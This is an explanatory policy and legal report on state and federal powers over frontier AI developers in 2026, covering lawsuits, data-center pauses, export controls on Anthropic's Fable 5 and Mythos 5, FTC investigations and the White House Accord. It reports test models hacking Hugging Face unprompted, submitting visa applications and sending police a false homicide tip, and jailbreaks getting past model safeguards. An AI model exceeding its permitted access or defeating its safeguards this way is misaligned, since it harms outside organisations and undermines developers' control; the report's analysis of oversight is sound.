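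The state's public-nuisance claim concerns conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, so it does not require a broken promise or a product on sale. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value, according to International Business Times UK. If a court accepts this argument, the claim would cover a prototype that no customer has used, which most consumer law would not. OpenAI could reply that its models attacked particular organisations, and that the wider danger to Californians is speculative.

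Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the order Bonta seeks would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. It would therefore affect frontier development directly. OpenAI might have to suspend some experiments until it could meet the court's terms, though the order would not forbid training. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter more to it than the civil penalties.

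The main disadvantage is delay. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a contested case could take years, by which time OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times. A judge can impose temporary restrictions before trial, but the state would have to show early on that its case was strong.

### Lawsuits about chatbots and their users

Most of the other state actions concern products. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. According to PPC Land (2026), the suit makes ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Florida accuses the company of releasing ChatGPT knowing it was harmful to users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). One order the state seeks would stop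 OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent.

In October a bipartisan group of eight states also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product. In January Bonta opened an investigation into nonconsensual sexually explicit images that people made with xAI's model, Grok.

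A state could win all of these cases without slowing a training run. OpenAI could add age checks, change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress and pay the penalties while its researchers kept working on the next model. The suits would affect training only if the developer had to change the underlying model to fix the product or the damages were large enough to change its plans.

Similarly, private liability law lets people who have suffered harm sue for compensation without waiting for an attorney general. Reuters counts more than 30 suits against OpenAI over a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The prospect of damages gives a developer a reason to be careful before it releases a model. It is a weaker deterrent for internal testing, because victims may not notice a break-in, as two of Anthropic's victims had not, or may never learn who was responsible.

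### Five offices change party

Attorneys general choose which cases to bring, so elections can change how a state uses its powers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won attorney-general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November 2026. Iowa leads the 15-state coalition investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Texas is a member, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The new attorneys general take office in January 2027 and could continue the inquiry, turn it into lawsuits or drop it.

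The change of party alone is unlikely to end it. Republicans started the coalition's inquiry and Florida's lawsuit, a Democrat brought California's lawsuit, and both parties were represented among the eight states that sued in October. In September, Bonta joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models.

Financial interests may divide the states more than party does. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report cited by the Los Angeles Times. Budget projections suggest that this funding helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a California official who tried to stop frontier training altogether would risk a large source of state revenue.

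### Land, water and electricity

Developers train and run their models in data centers, which need land, a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. States and their local governments control much of the access to these resources through zoning, water permits and the rules for connecting large customers to the grid. They can use these powers before anyone has trained a model in the building, and a shortage of electricity is a sufficient reason, so they don't have to prove that AI is dangerous.

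On 3 August 2026 Texas announced a pause on grid approvals for data centers. Such a pause delays projects that still need approval, but it does not in itself disconnect data centers that are already running, so a developer can continue training on the chips it has there. A company that can generate all its own power on site may also need the grid less.

The pause cannot separate frontier training from consumer products, because the same data center can train a new model one month and run existing ones for customers the next. A company short of capacity would choose which to cut. If it limited customers' use of its current models to protect its next training run, the pause would slow its products but not frontier development. It could also do the reverse. A general pause would also delay the many data centers that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

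The cloud companies that supply OpenAI and Anthropic can respond to the pause by looking for sites in other states or abroad. If they build there, the pause only delays AI development. The delay could be months or more for a company that had counted on Texas, since a new site needs its own land, power and permits. A moratorium by a single city or county would be even easier to avoid, because the next county may want the tax revenue. For residents worried about electricity bills or water, the pause works even if the data center goes to another state, because they don't have to share their supply with it.

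More states may try such measures. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and many candidates had promised to address data centers. If several states with plentiful electricity paused approvals together, companies would have fewer places to build and the delays would be longer. But each state would have a reason to resume approvals first, because it could then attract the investment the others were turning away.

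## Export controls and other national-security powers

The federal government has taken a frontier model off the market once, in June 2026, using a law that Congress wrote to control exports. No state has yet done so.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were released on 9 June and share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened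 civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

The letter took effect at once and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown.

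Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions and to its own foreign staff, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

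### The dispute over the evidence

The order began with a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Government officials considered this serious. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. If that was right, the public could use a model that Anthropic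 considered too dangerous to sell without strong safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily defeat those safeguards, the risk could be as large as those that prompt government intervention in other technologies.

Anthropic denied that the jailbreak did anything of the kind. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it turned up minor, known vulnerabilities. When the company later ran the same tests on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. On these results, foreign attackers could get everything the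 order withheld from other models, including one from a Chinese company.

Those were Anthropic's own tests, and the company had just filed for a stock-market listing. At least one outside tester was less reassuring about the safeguards in general. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote on the day of release that his team had extracted malicious answers to single questions within a few hours and, after two more days of work, had sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic could still accurately say that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but it did not mention how quickly the British team was progressing.

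The best evidence for Anthropic's side may come from the government's own testers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, examined the safeguards from before and after the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If the company's paraphrase is accurate, experts in Lutnick's own department thought well of the safeguards he had found inadequate.

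The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence when the order arrived. It also says it supports letting the government block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process that Congress has set out in law.

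Officials gave different accounts of what would end the ban. Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which Anthropic could not achieve by changing Fable 5. Semafor reported a further concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. Any of these could justify some restriction, but Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, so Anthropic could not tell from it what to do.

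Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent 12 questions to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked what the technical evidence was, what the criteria were for lifting the order, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Some export lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls the government's case persuasive because the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits afterwards. That is reasonable when a leak would be irreversible. But Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and if that is right, the same reasoning would justify suspending any powerful model at any time.

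### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to restrict exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. The bureau often restricts exports by publishing a rule or adding a foreign company to a list. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

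Commerce has fairly regularly sent these letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment that sell to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore says the tool is not new, but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. The earlier letters concerned specific foreign buyers, while Lutnick's covered every foreigner in the world.

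Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited, and both fit the order badly. One is a military-intelligence regulation that, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to people from every country, including Canada and Britain, and named no military-intelligence use.

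The other is section 4817 of the Act, which covers emerging technologies. The text published by FindLaw allows "interim controls", such as telling a company that it needs a licence. But the section applies to technology that several government departments have together identified as essential to national security, through a process that must include public comment. Commerce sent its letter three days after Anthropic released the models, which left no time for public comment on them. The section describes interim controls as one way of controlling technology that the process has already identified, so it does not clearly support the argument, which the government might make, that these controls exist for cases that cannot wait.

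### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The order applied to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Under the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is an export to that person's home country. For example, a laboratory in California that shows controlled designs to an engineer from India has exported them to India. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons, so they could lawfully have kept using Fable 5.

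It is much less clear that a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives controlled technology. Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been controlling:

- The model's weights. These are the best fit for export law, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and not customers.
- The model's outputs. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and specified no such items.
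- Access to the running model. Commerce has traditionally not treated foreigners' use of American software over the internet as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export law to remote use of controlled technology.

The order went furthest on access, where its legal basis is weakest. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Anthropic's customers see a model's answers but never its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that rivals can "distil" a model by training their own on large numbers of its answers, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The Harvard essay answers that a skilled programmer can similarly work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes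 finished programs. The analogy is good, but a court could find that distillation gives away far more for less effort.

Another possible defence was that the regulations exempt software its owner has already disseminated widely, and Anthropic had offered Fable 5 worldwide for three days. This defence would work best against the government's theory that giving people access to a model releases it, because under that theory Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the public. The defence would be harder to make for Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners.

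A further defence concerns "informational materials", a category that Congress protects from emergency economic sanctions for reasons of free speech. Commerce cannot use section 4817, on which Lutnick relied, to control technology covered by the exceptions in the sanctions statute, which include the one for informational materials. The Harvard essay, however, says the export regulations lack this protection. Whether an AI model is informational material is unsettled.

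### Why the courts may not settle it

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or lack evidence. But Section 4821, as printed in the U.S. Code, exempts the Commerce Department's functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking and judicial-review provisions. So Anthropic's main complaint, that the evidence was thin and the process unfair, is the one a court would be least able to hear.

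Courts have enforced such exemptions. In a 2021 case about computer files for 3D-printed guns, a federal appeals court held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the government's changes to the export rules, according to Hall Approved's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*. Moloney (2025) writes that foreign companies on Commerce's restricted list also get limited judicial review and often little explanation.

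Judges will usually still hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution or acted outside the statute altogether. A developer's most promising argument is that access to a model isn't an export, because that is a claim of this type. Even so, Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) advises caution about predicting that the government would lose, because courts give it wide leeway on national security.

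Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer which had built its legal-technology platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) says the complaint accused Commerce of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Courts generally dismiss a case once there is no longer an order to strike down, so the court may never rule on whether the order was lawful, and Commerce could send another developer a similar letter.

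### What the government obtained

Anthropic got its models back by changing Fable 5 and making promises. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before from ordinary customers doing routine programming.

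Anthropic's promises may prove more important than the classifier. The company promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government research. No federal statute requires a developer to do any of this.

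Lutnick described the outcome as if his department licensed AI models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that it had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although Congress has never created an approval procedure for AI models. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) argues that the review of new models that President Trump established on 2 June is voluntary in name only, because it is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. OpenAI acted as if the threat was real when it launched GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5.

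An order that might have failed in court still changed what two companies did. A developer loses customers every day it is offline, and it can negotiate a return to service faster than it can win a lawsuit.

### What the order did not reach

The order did not limit training. Export law covers items that leave the country, move from one foreign country to another, are transferred within a foreign country, or are released to a foreign person in the United States. Training a model in an American data center with American staff involves none of these, so Anthropic could lawfully have started training a successor to Fable 5 the same weekend.

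The order also did not forbid Americans to use the two models. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that people can register for an AI service with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. It adds that nothing in the directive stopped an American from asking the model questions and forwarding the answers abroad. Both points weaken the security case for the order, at least as a defense against a determined foreign government.

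The same letter might also have less effect next time. Greenberg Traurig advises companies that use frontier models to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and prepare to block them. If developers build reliable nationality checks, they could obey a future order and keep their American customers. Commerce would then need another legal basis to remove the model from the US market, its largest.

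Commerce could slow training indirectly by restricting developers' foreign staff. The weights of an unreleased model are also technology, and employees work with them long before any customer sees the product. A licence requirement for those weights could keep researchers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents off the project. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might exclude the people needed to fix a security problem, and that over time it would drive away foreign talent. A laboratory with many foreign researchers would lose months, but its American employees could keep working, and no export rule would let Lutnick order them to stop.

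The same law restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but those controls hold back foreign developers and leave American training runs alone.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure industry supplied what the country's defence required. It lets the president make companies fill government orders before others, direct the use of scarce materials and facilities, and collect information from industry. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

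The reporting duty that President Biden imposed on AI developers in 2023, since revoked, relied on the power to collect information. Developers had to tell the government about their training, cybersecurity and safety test results, as Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) explains. The duty applied before release, earlier than most duties under the state laws. But it only required reporting, so a developer could continue training after reporting an alarming test result.

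Whether the Act could support stronger measures depends partly on how "national defense" is defined. The definition the Mercatus Center quotes includes homeland security as well as military and energy production, so it would plausibly cover a model capable of attacking power grids. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks the Act among the most promising existing authorities, but concludes that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

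A president could most plausibly use the Defense Production Act against a training run by ordering a cloud company to serve the government first. A developer that rents its hardware, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, might then have to wait for computing capacity. The government would need a real use for that capacity, and a developer would argue in court that Congress passed the Act to increase production, not to prevent it. No president has tried this with a frontier model.

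### Emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The act is the basis of most American sanctions. Massey (2025) treats it, together with the Export Control Reform Act, as a means of controlling foreign access to AI models.

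Sanctions law would solve one of the problems with the Fable order. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so officials would not need to prove that a customer who uses a model has received the underlying technology. But the Harvard essay finds sanctions law a weaker basis overall, because it protects informational materials and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The existing emergency declaration on information technology concerns threats from foreign adversaries and was written with imports in mind.

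The president could block very little of a training run inside the United States. He could cut off a foreign investor, or a foreign customer who was paying for the work. To stop the run itself, he would have to claim that a developer's foreign shareholders give foreigners an interest in everything the developer does. A court would probably reject that claim, because accepting it would give him power over almost every large American company.

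### Procurement and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government is also a customer and can refuse to buy a developer's products. The Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* lists federal contracts and grants among the tools a president could use on AI without new legislation. A contract could require a developer to test its models in a certain way, or even to delay a project, but only if the developer wanted the contract enough to agree.

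*Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that, in a dispute with the Pentagon early in 2026, Anthropic declined to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. The company therefore lost business from firms that work for the Pentagon as well as its own military contracts.

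Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Forecast International noted in mid-June that the designation was still in force and the litigation was continuing. Rozenshtein calls the government's legal case dubious, and some commentators prematurely predicted in March that it would collapse at the first hearing.

The dispute raised the suspicion that Lutnick had issued the Fable order out of hostility to Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and presented it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. None of this proves hostility, and Amazon's report gave Lutnick a separate reason to act. But he gave no reasons in his letter, so outsiders had little evidence to counter the suspicion.

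The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on military use of Anthropic's models, while the Commerce Department wanted stronger safeguards against misuse by everyone else. Federal departments can therefore use their leverage over a developer to loosen restrictions on its models or to make them safer, depending on the department and its aims.

The Pentagon's label had little visible effect on the pace of Anthropic's development. The company released a preview of Mythos in April and Fable 5 in June, and filed to go public with a valuation above $900 billion. With that much private money behind it, Anthropic can afford to lose the government as a customer.

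### The need for Congress

A president who wanted to use these powers to halt a training run would also face the First Amendment. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that authority to constrain AI research must come from Congress. Even a statute could violate the rule against prior restraint, under which courts rarely let the government forbid speech in advance. Mark and Scher consider a system for keeping AI research classified to be a classic prior restraint, and restrictions on access to a model to be a milder, administrative kind. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, so he had no motive to exaggerate the obstacles.

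Their study also suggests how Congress could reduce the difficulty. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. A law that limited the production of weights, or the computing power used to make them, should therefore be easier to defend than one that stopped scientists from publishing ideas. The Atomic Energy Act, through which Congress restricted information about nuclear weapons, is a precedent for research secrecy.

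People who want very different laws are also calling for legislation. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, responded to the Fable order by calling on Congress to pass a framework for AI. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block the deployment of a model that independent assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Under his proposal, a developer could still keep training.

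## Federal inquiries, voluntary testing and the White House Accord

Because Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, federal officials have mostly dealt with developers by investigating them or making agreements with them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can compel a company to hand over its records. CAISI tests models before release if the developer agrees. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies promised in September 2026 to police themselves. ("Super intelligence" is the term President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.)

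### How the FTC can enforce a safety promise

The FTC's founding statute forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits elsewhere.

This law doesn't require a developer to publish a safety policy. But the FTC can sue a company that falsely tells the public it monitors its models closely. The FTC would have to show that the statement mattered to consumers, which is easier for a promise about how ChatGPT treats children than for one about a test environment that no customer sees. California's SB 53 makes this power more useful because it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so they can't avoid the risk of a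 lawsuit by saying nothing.

The FTC could bring an unfairness case even if the developer had made no promise, and the case could cover an unreleased model. But the injury must be to consumers. The break-ins of summer 2026 mostly affected other companies' systems, so the FTC would have to show that the harm reached those companies' customers or argue that the companies were themselves consumers.

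If the FTC finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or ask a federal court to do so. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and in 2021 the Supreme Court made it much harder for the agency to recover money for consumers. Most cases end in a settlement, which the FTC turns into an order that commonly lasts 20 years. A company that breaks the order can be fined. Facebook settled a case about its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the resulting order.

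In data-security cases, the FTC has often required a company to run a security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. A similar order covering a developer's test environments would amount to a compulsory audit, which no federal law now requires. The FTC has also made companies delete algorithms. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to destroy facial-recognition models built with users' pictures. That remedy suits a model made from data the company should not have used, but if a model escaped from a badly secured test, a court would probably want a closer link between the violation and the model before ordering its destruction.

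### The inquiry into the AI laboratories

The FTC's investigation became public on 30 September 2026. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), an official described it as industry-wide and said it included OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the research group that had analysed the Hugging Face attack. METR may simply hold useful evidence, so its inclusion doesn't mean that the FTC suspects it of anything.

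On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The request for marketing material suggests that the agency is comparing what the companies told customers with what happened internally. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

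Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that individuals at other AI companies received similar demands, but a spokesperson would not name them. Anthropic told prospective investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in filings for investors, so the warning is weak evidence of what the FTC intends. By early November the agency had not announced formal action against anyone.

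The FTC can also demand answers from companies under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. In October it ordered nine companies to answer questions about personalised pricing. According to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026), they had 45 days to answer, although a company can petition to limit or quash such an order. The FTC could use the same power to make every frontier developer, including those that have disclosed no incidents, describe how it contains its test models.

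Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, says that logs of the incidents show the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own. His description fits Anthropic's three break-ins, in which the models had been told to attack a target, better than it fits OpenAI's, in which nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The distinction may not matter much in an FTC case, because the agency can prove deception or unfairness without proving that the company intended harm.

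### CAISI and the presidential order of June 2026

CAISI's agreements let the government examine a model before its public release, which an FTC inquiry cannot do. The testing began under President Biden. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as focused on national-security risks, particularly cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models.

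Trump planned to sign an order adding a broader review in May 2026 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He did so after calls from David Sacks and others in the technology industry, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). He signed a narrower version on 2 June. Under that version, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, has the central role and runs classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).

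Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) sets out how the review should work:

1. The NSA's director, after consulting other security officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".

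The order required officials to design this framework by 1 August. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 seven weeks before that deadline.

Unlike a compute threshold, the NSA's test could cover a dangerous model that took relatively little computation to train. But since the benchmarks are classified, the public can't check whether officials apply them consistently. The review is also designed to precede a release, so it doesn't obviously apply to a model used only internally, like OpenAI's prototype.

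A developer can legally decline to take part. It can also release a model after an alarming result, because the review has no pass mark. The order expressly creates no licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement (Pillsbury, 2026). After the Fable 5 directive, though, refusing is riskier than these voluntary terms suggest.

The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), this includes anyone who "employs AI agents to unlawfully access data for use in a criminal purpose". Nobody has shown that OpenAI's or Anthropic's tests had a criminal purpose, so this part of the order is a much greater threat to hackers than to developers who lose control of an experiment.

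### What the six companies signed

The Accord is a single page. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it on 29 September after meeting Trump at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor models during both training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or otherwise gaining unintended access to computer systems.
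- A team inside the company makes sure that the controls and monitoring work, and fixes them if they don't.
- An independent external auditor assesses the same things.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The first layer covers training, so on paper the Accord applies to a model from the beginning. It also fits what went wrong in the summer, when models entered systems that nobody had meant them to enter. But the Accord lets each company design its own controls and gives no official the power to halt a training run. The signatories promise to "meet regularly to establish standards". Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust problems, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

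No court can enforce the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text supports turning the commitments into law only "over time". President Biden brokered similar promises from AI companies in 2023. The cloud companies Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the Accord, and neither has any foreign developer.

The FTC could still give the Accord some legal force. A company that ignored it would break no law, but one that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor could face a deception case. State attorneys general could bring similar cases under their own laws. The more specifically the companies describe what they have done, the easier such a case would be.

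On 3 December administration officials met the six companies and set dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

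The companies only have to aim for the board meeting, which is odd because a board can normally meet at any time. They will also hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would presumably check. But Illinois does not require audits until 2028, so the Accord could bring outside auditors into these companies a year sooner than any state law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

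On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Ferguson is one of three vice chairs, so the official in charge of investigating the laboratories also helps decide how the administration should treat them. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run the force's working group on the Accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

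Its first public act came five days after the announcement. Anthropic had discovered in late September that its models had misused outside systems during testing, and it told the Force on 9 October. One test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* recounts another case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a homicide tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Anthropic regarded the real-world effects as minimal and has restricted some of its models' internet access during testing.

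The Force responded the same day by telling all AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents and fix the problems. It called this a national-security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalty (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The Force also has no evident legal power to impose such a duty. When it adopted its charter on 15 October, it reportedly agreed to study, among other questions, whether the law should require laboratories to report breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. This suggests that its 9 October demand had not already created a legal requirement.

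Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and another vice chair, is to build the reporting system. The Force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It plans a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection with the Justice Department and the FTC, according to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

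The Force's own report to Trump is due after 120 days, which is 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, or 12 February if counted, as Stan does, from the adoption of the charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the report will cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the potential consequences of excessive regulation. The report can recommend a reporting law, which Congress would have to pass.

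### The argument over self-policing

The administration opposes stricter regulation partly because, Trump says, it would weaken the United States in its competition with China. Ferguson adds that large companies could use fears about safety to obtain rules that protect them from smaller rivals. Both he and Trump say the government will enforce existing law against bad conduct, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Clayton puts the responsibility on developers. He told an interviewer that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He wants a candid exchange that keeps the government informed without holding developers back.

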